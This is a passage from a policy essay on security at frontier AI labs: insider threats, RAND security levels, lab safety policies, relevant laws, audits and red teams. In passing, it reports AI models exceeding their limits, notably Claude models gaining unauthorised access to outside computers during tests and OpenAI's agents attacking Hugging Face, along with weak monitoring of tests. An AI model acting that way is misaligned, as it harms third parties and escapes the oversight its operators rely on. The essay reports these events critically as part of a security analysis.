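Monitoring can damage the loyalty that a lab depends on. In *Stripped of Agency* (2021), Thiel, Bonner and colleagues found that monitored employees broke rules more often than others. In an experiment, people who were told that software was monitoring them also cheated more on a task. Monitored people seemed to feel less responsible for their own conduct. Cheating in an experiment is very different from stealing a training recipe, so the study is only a warning that surveillance can encourage some of the misconduct it is meant to prevent.

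*The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), a CERT study by Moore and colleagues, surveyed organisations that ran insider-threat programmes. It looked at whether staff felt engaged in their work, connected to their colleagues and supported by their organisation. Organisations where staff felt better supported reported less misconduct by insiders, and support was more clearly linked to misconduct than engagement or connection was.

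The evidence is weak because the survey was small and relied on organisations to describe themselves. Misconduct may also have caused some of the poor support, since a company often becomes less pleasant to work for after a theft. The explanation is still plausible, because CERT's cases include many people who took files after a refused promotion or a quarrel over credit, and a fair hearing might have changed what some of them did.

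Supportive management in this sense means that managers explain decisions about pay and give people credit for their work. Staff can appeal to someone other than their own boss, and those with debts or family trouble can get help before an outsider offers it in exchange for access. The lab also tells staff what it monitors and why. Most of these practices are worth adopting even if they turn out to have little effect on theft.

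It would help most with people who have a grievance, and hardly at all with a planted insider, who took the job to get the files. It might not have stopped Ding either, since nothing in the public account suggests that he resented Google. He seems to have wanted his own company and to have seen Google's files as a quick way to build one.

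## What defence against a state would require, and its cost

Treating researchers well gives them less reason to steal, but a foreign intelligence service doesn't need a resentful employee. It can plant an engineer, threaten an employee's relative or eavesdrop from across the street. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues designed ISL4 and ISL5 with such services in mind. Researchers bear much of the burden, because keeping an idea secret means restricting the people who know it.

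### ISL3: a strict office

ISL3 resembles how security-conscious defence contractors already work. Ines does all her research on company machines, since a personal laptop could carry malware the lab can't detect. She can't plug in a USB stick, which could bring malware in or take files out. She reads outside websites in a separate browser so that a malicious page can't easily reach her work sessions. She downloads strangers' code to a separate environment, because just copying a repository can sometimes run an attacker's program.

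She locks her notebook away when she goes to lunch so that cleaners and visitors can't read it. Film on the windows stops anyone in the building opposite from reading her whiteboard. Security staff occasionally check her desk, and technicians sometimes take a laptop apart to look for a hidden radio or a keylogger, which records what someone types.

She can still work from home, travel where she likes and have dinner with friends from other labs.

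### ISL4: shielded rooms and questions about friends

At ISL4 Ines can log in remotely only from approved, fixed offices, so she can't work from a hotel or a train. At the door of the sensitive area she leaves her phone and watch in a locker, because an attacker can use a hacked phone as a microphone. A scanner then checks her fingerprint, which would have stopped an intern at Google from using Linwei Ding's badge.

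The building has no Wi-Fi, because someone outside could pick up the signals. The computers that run the most sensitive work have no internet connection, so malware on them has no easy way to send anything out, although an employee could still carry data away.

Equipment also gives off faint radio signals. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that an eavesdropper could use these signals to reconstruct the picture on a computer monitor from a distance. Metal shielding around a room blocks the signals. Speech makes windows vibrate, and a spy can recover the words by bouncing a laser off the glass, so the lab masks the vibrations with noise. Staff discuss the most sensitive ideas only in soundproof rooms.

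When Ines leaves, guards may search her bag for drives and printouts, but they can't find an idea she has memorised. ISL4 therefore also extends to her private life:

- She needs approval for foreign trips, during which a local intelligence service could copy her laptop or approach her.
- She reports relationships that could create a conflict of interest or that somebody could use to put pressure on her.
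- The lab reviews her papers and blog posts for accidental disclosures.
- If she has high-level access, she has to take holidays, so that a colleague does her job for a while and may notice something odd.
- A security team compares door records, travel, unusual meetings and the content of her messages.

Staff would probably resent the last of these most.

ISL4 also calls for encryption that a future quantum computer could not break, because a state can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later. This risk matters more for diplomatic secrets than for a training technique that competitors will have discovered for themselves by then.

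### ISL5: living next to the laboratory

At ISL5, Ines can't work remotely or discuss her research outside approved rooms, even with colleagues. The building must meet the standard that US intelligence agencies set for rooms where they handle their most sensitive secrets. Different compartments buy equipment from different suppliers, so that one tampered shipment doesn't expose them all. Staff can't relax the rules to repair a broken system faster.

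Everyone with access to the most sensitive insights needs a security clearance or an equivalent check. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit this access to people within one country's clearance system and exclude foreign nationals. The lab may also require staff to live on site, where they are easier to protect and a state's recruiters have fewer chances to meet them alone.

The United States tried something similar during the Second World War, when it housed atomic scientists at an isolated, guarded site at Los Alamos. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed British security checks, was able to drive to nearby Santa Fe in 1945 and give a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb. The arrangement may still have prevented other leaks.

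### What takes years, and what needs a government

A lab can ban phones from a room within a day, but building a shielded office, getting it accredited and vetting hundreds of people can take years, as can checking where every piece of hardware came from. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs that might need ISL4 or ISL5 to start these tasks early.

Some of the work also requires powers that a company lacks. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, proposes a national programme to supply them. Nevo also co-wrote RAND's work on weights and insights, so his proposal does not independently support that work.

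A company screening an applicant can call former managers but can't search intelligence files. Nevo wants federal agencies to develop background checks for AI lab staff with sensitive access, and points to the nuclear industry as a precedent. The checks might require exceptions to employment law.

An intelligence agency may learn that a foreign intelligence service plans to approach a lab's employees. It can share the details only with someone at the lab who has a security clearance, so Nevo wants the government to grant key people clearances faster.

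**Realistic attacks.** He wants the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to test important AI systems every three months by attacking them with secret software flaws and physical break-ins. Commercial testers can't reproduce everything a state can do.

**Buildings.** Nevo estimates that full-scale data centres at the top security level would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners. Secure offices for researchers would presumably cost far less, since they don't have to hold thousands of chips.

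Government clearances may not suit the labs. Thiergart (2025) said in her talk *Security* that the US clearance process was too slow for the AI industry and that labs could not replace many of their technical staff who are not US citizens. Most labs would therefore find RAND's nationality rule very hard to follow.

### The SL5 Task Force

Lisa Thiergart helps to lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. SL5 is RAND's highest security level for model weights, the counterpart of ISL5. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

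The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) describes a network with no outside connections. Inside it, smaller "weight enclaves" hold the models, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

The draft is more lenient than ISL5 in places. In 2025 Thiergart said that frontier engineers would not want to move to a data centre in the desert. The draft lets them work in San Francisco if the office meets the same physical standards and two encryption devices from different suppliers protect the link. It also replaces government clearances with five grades of private vetting. Only people in the top grade may enter the protected areas without an escort, and they have to work in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether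 private vetting is enough.

The arrangement looks better suited to protecting weights than insights. In her talk, Thiergart said that compartments as strict as those in US intelligence would reduce productivity too much, whereas ISL5 depends on them. On an isolated network without strict compartments, the weights would be hard to copy, but an engineer recruited by a state could still learn about many projects and leave with the ideas in his head.

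The option to switch on SL5 later also protects research insights poorly, because a state can steal them before the lab decides to switch or during the six months that follow. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page from IST, which hosts the project, adds that unless something changes, labs will probably automate much of AI research before SL5 is ready. If so, the period when spying is most valuable would begin before the defences were finished.

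### Government help in 2026

Several government programmes of 2026 concern the testing of AI models, not lab security. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Microsoft signed a similar agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA had a key role in a voluntary US testing programme.

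Testing models can show officials which ones a foreign state would most want to steal, but it doesn't make theft harder. If officials keep copies of the models, the foreign state has another place to steal them from.

Other efforts may come closer to protecting labs. According to a CNBC report summarised by the Greek news site Reporter, the US government has announced Gold Eagle, a partnership with companies to find and counter cyber threats. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was developing secret safety measures with AI companies. Since the measures are secret, outsiders can't judge whether they would stop a spy.

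Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, propose more direct help. They would extend the NSA's existing partnerships with private industry to frontier labs that want help detecting and analysing threats. This would have been useful to OpenAI in 2023, when its executives decided on their own that a hacker had no foreign ties.

### Are the physical measures worth it?

The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether rooms need soundproofing, shielding and protection against stray signals. Some with a background in cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential for defence against a state.

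Each group may be generalising from the cases it has seen. Cybersecurity specialists investigate break-ins over networks, while intelligence officers have planted microphones or searched for them. But I think the two views are largely compatible. If a lab has weak logins, a state has no reason to point a laser at its windows. Once the lab has closed the easier routes, a state has more reason to try the windows. Shielding therefore adds little at ISL2 and may be necessary at ISL4.

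The recorder that OpenAI found shows that physical spying is a practical threat, but it is not evidence for the expensive measures. Soundproof walls would have made no difference because the device was already inside the room, and metal shielding would not have stopped it from saving speech to a memory card. A weekly search and a ban on personal electronics would have been cheaper and more useful.

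The specialists also disagreed about whether strong security is worth the delay to research, but the panel was unbalanced on this question. Only one of the 20 participants was listed as an AI researcher, while four were security engineers, four were security leaders and three specialised in human spying. People who defend labs may be poor judges of how much research a security measure prevents, even if they are good judges of what it stops.

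### Do secrets get out anyway?

Secrecy can only buy time, because researchers publish, change jobs and rediscover each other's ideas. The amount of time varies a great deal.

DeepSeek released its rival to OpenAI's o1 about four months after o1 first appeared. Some research secrets can give a lab a longer lead. The 2022 finding that smaller models trained on more text often do better overturned advice that OpenAI researchers had published in January 2020. A lab that had found the mistake early and kept it secret could have trained better models for two years at no extra cost.

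Edwin Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) surveyed 100 American companies about how quickly ordinary industrial secrets leak, and found that the details of a new product or process generally reached competitors within about a year. These figures are managers' estimates from long before the internet, but they fall between those for the two AI examples.

Rosen and Covino estimate that China's AI industry is seven to eight months behind the American frontier. The gap also reflects chips, money and whatever has already leaked, so it does not measure how long a single insight stays valuable. But it suggests how much a state might gain from stealing a lab's best current methods all at once.

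A head start of a few months can be valuable if someone uses it well. The companies that got early access to Anthropic's Mythos, for example, could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. A foreign state that had stolen the training method could have shortened that head start.

A large state can supply the chips, data and engineers needed to use a stolen insight. If export controls limit its chips, it may also value efficiency more than an American lab does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that China's DeepSeek reportedly matched leading American models on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power.

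History also suggests that states can use what they steal. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American design that Fuchs had described, and historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) compared two decades of East German informants' reports with the performance of different industries. It found that spying narrowed the productivity gap with West Germany, and that most of the gain came from a relatively small number of high-quality pieces of information.

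The best objection to secrecy is that openness produces discoveries. After Google published the transformer in 2017, outside researchers improved it in ways that Google could then use. But a state that steals an idea publishes nothing in return, so the benefits of openness are a reason to publish more, not to tolerate spies. However, the compartments, travel rules and publication reviews used against spies also obstruct useful exchanges, including those between a lab's own teams.

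### Putting a price on the delay

A rough calculation can show when protection pays. Suppose ISL5 slowed a whole lab's research by 20 per cent, which is only a guess. The lab would lose

12 × 0.20 = 2.4 months of progress per year.

Suppose also that a successful theft would wipe out an eight-month lead. To break even, ISL5 would have to reduce the yearly chance of such a theft by

2.4 ÷ 8 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points.

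Cutting the chance from 40 to 10 per cent would save just enough to cover the cost. If the lab thought the chance was only 20 per cent to begin with, even perfect protection would cost more than it saved.

Now suppose the lab applied ISL5 to a tenth of its researchers, and that this slowed the lab as a whole by 2 per cent, or 0.24 months a year. If their work accounted for half of the lead, the break-even reduction would be

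0.24 ÷ 4 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

Strict protection is therefore much easier to justify for a few projects. But the lab has to know which projects matter, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a lab may not be able to rely on protecting only its most valuable secrets. The calculation also omits the cost of the buildings and any harm other than lost months of lead, such as a state using a stolen method to develop weapons.

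Competition makes a lab less willing to slow down for security. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said that AI leaders could not sacrifice speed for security, and added: "It is more important to them to move fast than to be secure." He was describing the leaders' incentives, which may favour speed even if the result is bad for their country. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, as NDTV reported.

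Nevo makes the same point about incentives. A lab that spends heavily on security falls behind if its competitors don't, and it suffers only part of the harm when a foreign state steals from it. The protection it buys is also incomplete. Suppose five labs have discovered the same technique and each has a 10 per cent chance of losing it to a state this year. The chance that the state gets it is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41 per cent.

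If one lab made itself completely secure, the chance would fall only to 34 per cent (1 − 0.9^4). If all five halved their risk, it would fall to 23 per cent (1 − 0.95^5).

Common rules would therefore achieve more than one lab's sacrifice, without putting any lab at a disadvantage to the others. The rules could still slow every lab relative to foreign competitors. In a separate study of how governments might strengthen AI security, RAND warned that overly strict requirements could hold back innovation, shut out small companies and make the United States less competitive.

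## What labs have promised and what the law requires

Governments have only begun to write common rules for lab security. Until recently, each frontier lab set its own standard in a published policy that requires stronger protection for models that could be more dangerous. The labs wrote these policies to prevent catastrophes, such as a terrorist using a stolen model to make a biological weapon, so the policies mostly cover model weights and barely cover documents like Ines's.

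### What Anthropic's promises leave out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. For the most capable models of the time, it required protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The security measures had to prevent theft of the model weights by most attackers, including criminal groups, industrial spies, ordinary insiders and state hackers who try the same methods on many companies. They did not have to stop a state operation aimed specifically at Anthropic.

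Anthropic's standard also excludes some insiders from the threats it aims to stop. At first, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, according to Anthropic's history of the policy, the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under the standard.

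Anthropic called this revision minor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the exclusion could apply to any employee with access to the systems that process weights. If he is right, the standard leaves out the people best placed to steal the weights. In Anthropic's favour, few companies publish what their defences are not meant to stop, and it could not truthfully have promised to stop every insider.

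The exclusion matters less for research insights, because ASL-3 does not cover them. The security aim stated in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is to keep people from illicitly obtaining model weights. An Anthropic engineer who copied a thousand design files, as Linwei Ding did at Google, would not put the company in breach of the standard.

Anthropic came closest to a promise about insights in October 2024, when it described the controls it planned for ASL-3. These included clearance levels and detailed permissions for "training techniques and hyperparameters" (the settings of a training run), monitoring of access to valuable intellectual property, and regular searches of its offices for listening devices. Anthropic said many of the measures were already in place but labelled the whole list non-binding.

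### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Defence against states now falls mostly in the second category.

If a model could help a well-funded team build a new kind of biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that its developer have security roughly at RAND's level 4 for weights, which is meant to stop most operations by leading states. For itself, Anthropic plans protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3. It also publishes a roadmap of more ambitious goals, but calls them "not hard commitments". The roadmap's security goal is to prevent the theft, sabotage or manipulation of Anthropic's models, so it doesn't cover insights either.

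Anthropic gives the same reason that Nevo gives for common rules. If a lab stops to build better defences while others continue, the least careful labs may end up in front. This is a fair argument for changing a promise that a lab expects to break, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic could not set itself a binding target somewhere between ASL-3 and level 4.

Some of the plans would protect research as well as weights. Anthropic says it will log all critical development work, and have AI search the logs for suspicious insiders, once AI can greatly accelerate AI research. This might reveal an engineer collecting other teams' training recipes. Anthropic also recommends that labs at that stage be able to restrain even their chief executives from misusing the models, but this is a recommendation for the industry rather than a commitment of its own.

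Anthropic has revised the policy three times since, most recently in May 2026. The changes it lists cover topics such as weapons thresholds and outside reviewers, and none adds a duty to protect insights.

### The other four labs

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 is the most specific about attackers, because it uses RAND's security levels for protecting model weights. Google recommends roughly level 2 for a model that could give serious help with weapons or hacking, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research.

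OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger security for models whose capabilities it classes as "High". At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The controls it lists, such as layered defences, least privilege and independent audits, are sensible, but OpenAI does not specify how capable an attacker they should stop. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking.

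Meta and xAI are brief on the subject:

| Lab | Whom it claims to stop | What it excludes or leaves open | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminal groups, industrial spies, ordinary insiders | Sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state, targeted state operations | Weights |
| Google DeepMind | Depends on the model, up to most operations by leading states | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights |
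| OpenAI | No stated grade of attacker | Whether it expects to stop a state | Highly capable models |
| Meta (February 2025) | Hackers and thieves in general | For the riskiest models, anything not "technically feasible and commercially practicable" to prevent | Models |
| xAI (August 2025) | "A motivated non-state actor" | States | "Critical model information" |

xAI's phrase is broad enough to include a training recipe as well as the weights. It is also too vague for an outsider to test. None of the five promises that a named kind of attacker will be unable to read its chat channels or documents.

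### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026

A lab can do more than it has promised, and both of these companies moved large numbers of staff to security during the year.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a company-wide effort that began in early April and took priority over research where necessary. Anthropic had a new model, Mythos, that well-resourced attackers might want, and its staff were using AI agents on a scale that its older access controls and monitoring could not handle. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and postponed most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

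Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems containing weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to check each other's identity before communicating. These are good measures against stolen tokens and weight theft.

But the published list does not include access to chat or documents. In October, Cathedral's agents read Slack messages after getting in through sales and personnel software. Version 3.0 of the policy had named central controls on outside applications as a likely precaution against weight theft, and Anthropic expected to meet that standard. Cathedral did not reach the weights, so the intrusion does not show that Anthropic failed to meet it, only that intruders can read a lab's internal messages even when its weights are protected.

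OpenAI made its main effort after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Months earlier, two employees had emailed executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to Frenkel and colleagues, the executives replied that the tests had to proceed quickly so the models could be released on time.

One person told Reuters that in August Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security. The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* refers instead to a quarter of "product" engineers, and TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* says a quarter of developers set aside "some time". The reports do not establish whether these people worked on security full-time for a month or only for a few afternoons,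 which is an important difference.

OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* reports that more than 250 people took part in the sprint, covering over 100 service areas, and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Codex helped list the company's systems, sort the reported flaws and write repairs. The engineers found that 37 per cent of the reports were duplicates, and they reproduced 19.5 per cent of findings on a running system. The rest could still be dangerous, since some tests fail because the test system is missing a component.

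OpenAI also found that some approved repairs had not yet reached every machine that needed them. The same thing had happened in May, when two employees' devices had not received the setting that would have blocked the TanStack malware. A count of completed repairs can therefore overstate how much safer a company is. OpenAI did not say how many serious flaws there were in total, how many were still open, or whether the 100 areas included Slack and research documents.

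On 2 November OpenAI announced its exercise with Cathedral as part of its next "internal security sprint". NDTV reported that Reuters had recently asked the company about years of employee complaints over security. The timing suggests that the announcement was partly a response to those questions, though OpenAI must have been negotiating with Cathedral beforehand.

### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that covers security at frontier labs.

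| Law | What the developer must do about security | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers how it will secure unreleased weights | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
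| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains what "adequate" means. A lab that signs it must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. The lab then adopts measures to stop them, such as multifactor authentication, background checks on staff who could reach the weights, and regular attacks by a test team. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it, so it must show by other means that its protection is adequate.

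California's law leaves more of the framework's content to the developer. It requires a large developer to describe how it will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", but sets no minimum level of protection. Once the developer has published its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer does not follow it.

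This gives a lab a reason to promise little in the document it writes to satisfy the law. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it wrote to satisfy SB 53. The separation has an innocent explanation, since the statute sets specific thresholds for catastrophic risk, while Anthropic's policy uses the term in its plain meaning. The compliance framework is still the first place to look for what Anthropic must do in California.

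The penalties also differ enormously in size. For a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be

$20 billion × 0.03 = $600 million.

California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which such a lab earns in about 26 minutes. Several violations would cost more, and a public lawsuit could hurt the lab more than the fine.

None of the three laws directly requires a lab to protect algorithmic insights. The California wording covers unreleased weights. The European measures also focus on weights, though some of them protect research as a side effect. Multifactor authentication that a lab introduces to guard its models also protects Ines's channel, but rules about who may open the servers that hold the weights do not.

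American trade-secret law does not require labs to protect their methods, but it gives them another kind of incentive to do so. A company can sue over a stolen secret only if it took reasonable measures to protect it. If Ines's method had been in a channel that 3,000 people could read, a defendant might argue that the lab had not treated it as a secret, and the lab might lose the case.

### Would the 2023 breach be public today?

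OpenAI did not break an obvious disclosure rule when it kept quiet about the hack in 2023. State data breach laws require companies to notify people whose personal information has been stolen, and OpenAI's executives said the hacker had taken no customer data.

The newer AI laws would not have changed much. SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorised access counts only if it involves model weights and results in death or bodily injury. Reading about GPT-4's design in a chat channel falls far below that threshold. New York's law shortens the deadline to 72 hours but, like California's, covers safety incidents rather than stolen research.

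Under the European code, a lab must send the EU's AI Office an initial report within five days if its model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. A theft of sufficiently important design details might qualify. Officials have to protect trade secrets, so the public would probably still not hear about the breach.

The rule most likely to make such a theft public is a US Securities and Exchange Commission rule meant to inform investors. Since December 2023, it has required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule covers any information on the company's systems, including research documents and chat. It did not apply to OpenAI in 2023, because OpenAI was private and the rule was not yet in force. Alphabet and Meta are subject to it, as is any other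 lab that lists its shares in the United States.

Even this rule depends on the company's judgement. Executives who thought a breach trivial, as OpenAI's executives did, could decide in good faith that it was immaterial. The attorney general can also delay a disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety. So a breach like OpenAI's could remain secret, although executives at a listed company would take a legal risk by hiding one that had lost the company an important lead.

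### How an outsider can check

**Audits.** Many technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, pay accountants to examine their security controls and report to customers. An auditor can confirm that the company removed departing employees' accounts on time throughout the year. These reports usually cover the products customers buy and the controls the company has chosen to list, so a lab can pass even if every employee can read its research code.

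Anthropic also promises outside review of some of its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, has been able to request such a review and has had to approve the reviewer. This makes it harder for managers to choose a friendly reviewer. But the reports are about catastrophic risk, and the public versions omit sensitive passages.

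**Red-team exercises.** A red team is a group that a company permits to attack it. In 2025 OpenAI hired the security firm SpecterOps to attack its corporate, cloud and production systems continuously, SecurityWeek reported. Corporate systems are where a company keeps its documents and chat. A successful attack proves that a route existed, but a failed one proves little unless outsiders know how long the team tried and what it was forbidden to touch, and companies rarely publish either. OpenAI had announced the SpecterOps arrangement more than a year before Hacktron got in through the forum.

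Two teams can reveal more than one if they work separately. Suppose the first finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 per cent. If it finds about that share of all flaws, the total is

30 ÷ 0.30 = 100.

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 flaws, so about 42 are left. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. If both teams tend to find the same flaws, the overlap is too large and the method underestimates how many remain. This could easily happen at OpenAI if Cathedral and the company's own staff both rely on OpenAI's models, so Cathedral should use some other tools as well.

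Volný's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* noted that no results of Cathedral's work had appeared when OpenAI announced it. If OpenAI publishes only the number of flaws it repaired, outsiders will not be able to make this calculation.

Bug bounties let outsiders test a company's security without being hired. In November 2026 OpenAI more than quadrupled its typical rewards for medium, high and critical flaws. It now pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in ChatGPT, Codex or its developer platform, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, or about $172,000 with bonuses. The $100,000 maximum dates from March 2025, when OpenAI raised it from $20,000.

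Volný reports that OpenAI gave $51,577 as an example of the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over an account with one click. That is almost eight times what Hacktron received for getting into employees' accounts and the code repository. Larger rewards should persuade more skilled people to look for flaws, and some to report flaws they might otherwise have sold. A foreign intelligence service could still outbid OpenAI, since the best zero-days sell for up to $2.5 million.

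Published rewards show what a company will pay, but not how many reports it ignores. The researchers whose reports OpenAI at first disregarded had also found flaws that would have exposed its internal code and users' chat logs, according to Frenkel and colleagues. Outsiders could judge a programme better if the company published how long serious flaws went unfixed and which systems researchers were not allowed to test.

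**Incident reports.** A company's own reports can be frank. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on some contractors' conversations for about eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious item in the company's Risk Report. Nobody outside the company would have known without the disclosure, but throughout those months a reader of Anthropic's policy would have assumed that the filters were on.

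Reporting deadlines also have no effect until the company notices the incident. Beginning in April 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman who had questioned the company, published a letter objecting that the first case had gone undetected for roughly three months. The letter added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught it.

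Anthropic has said that it used to review mostly samples of test records after the fact, but now monitors high-risk tests as they happen. An intruder reading a chat channel is harder to notice than a model attacking strangers' computers, and a 15-day or 72-hour deadline would not begin until someone noticed the intrusion.

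## Comparing controls: insurance claims, breach records and expert ratings

Undetected intrusions also distort the evidence about which controls work. A lab that can afford either compartmentalized access or better monitoring this year, but not both, would like to know how many leaks each prevents. It has four kinds of evidence, and each can mislead it in a different way.

In a trial, researchers give a security control to some people at random and withhold it from others, so a later difference probably comes from the control. Applying the result to a different setting or outcome is risky. The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health counted clicks by hospital staff, while an AI lab wants to know whether a control prevents research theft.

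Insurance claims can be used to compare companies that have a control with companies that don't. But the companies chose whether to adopt the control, and a company that takes one precaution usually takes several, so the combined effect of all of them can be mistaken for the effect of one.

Breach records describe how past intruders got in. They cover only organisations that had a breach and noticed it, so a route can look rare because it is hard to detect.

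Experts can rate any attack, including those that leave no trace. Their ratings are judgments, not counts of incidents, which is easy to forget when most experts agree.

### What companies with fewer claims have in common

*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023 by the insurance broker and consultancy Marsh McLennan, compared many controls at once. Marsh McLennan's clients fill in long questionnaires about their security, and the study matched their answers with the incidents they reported to insurers in the United States between November 2020 and November 2021.

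For each yes-or-no question, it divided the share of companies answering "no" that had an incident by the share of companies answering "yes" that did. A ratio of 2 means companies without the control were twice as likely to have had an incident.

| Control | Ratio | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings on systems ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% |
| Managing administrator rights on individual computers | 2.92 | 35% |
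| Advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| A team or contractor that monitors for intrusions | 2.19 | 88% |
| Aiming to patch high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% |
| Simulated phishing at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Aiming to patch critical flaws within a week | 1.57 | 53% |

Hardening wins easily, but the figure depends on the 4 per cent of companies that lacked it. Across all industries, 9.6 per cent of companies had an incident that year. If that rate applies to the same companies, the rate among those with hardening was

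9.6 ÷ (0.96 + 0.04 × 5.58) ≈ 8.1 per cent,

and the rate among the others was about 45 per cent. A company that doesn't enforce basic settings when nearly all its peers do is probably behind on much else, and the ratio blames all its troubles on the settings. The group is also small. In a sample of 1,000 companies it would contain 40, of which 18 had an incident, and chance alone could move the ratio anywhere between about 3.6 and 7.4. Marsh McLennan gives neither the sample size nor margins of error.

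The two rows on patching are another sign that the ratios partly measure general diligence. Critical flaws are more dangerous than high-severity ones, yet patching critical flaws quickly has the lower ratio. The most likely reason is that only very well-run companies also patch high-severity flaws within a week.

A high ratio is also a poor guide to which control to work on next. Even if the ratios were entirely causal, getting the last 4 per cent of companies to adopt hardening would cut the overall incident rate only from 9.6 to 8.1 per cent. Getting every company to patch high-severity flaws within a week would cut it to 5.0 per cent, because three quarters don't do so yet. A lab should therefore look first for controls it lacks or has only partly installed. At OpenAI, for example, hardening was still incomplete when the TanStack malware arrived.

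### The puzzle of partial MFA

Multifactor authentication scored surprisingly badly in the same study. The ratio was 1.25 for requiring it for remote logins, 0.85 for administrators and 0.84 for the most sensitive data. Companies with either of the last two rules had incidents nearly a fifth more often than companies without them.

Marsh McLennan interprets a ratio below one as no discernible effect. MFA's ratio may be that low because some companies introduced it after being attacked, or because they held data that attackers wanted. Chance may also explain some of the difference. Whatever lowered the ratio was strong enough to hide MFA's benefit, even though MFA stopped nearly all attacks with leaked passwords in Microsoft's data. A distortion of that size could just as easily raise another control's ratio from 1.2 to 1.6, so the lower half of the ranking is not very reliable.

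Companies that answered "yes" to all three questions did better, with a ratio of 1.44, or about 31 per cent fewer incidents (1 − 1/1.44). Marsh McLennan concludes that MFA works well only when a company uses it everywhere. This makes sense, because a lab that uses MFA on 99 per cent of its 3,000 accounts still has 30 without it for an intruder to try. But companies that answered "yes" to all three questions are also more thorough than those that did so for only one, so we can't tell from the data how much of the improvement came from MFA.

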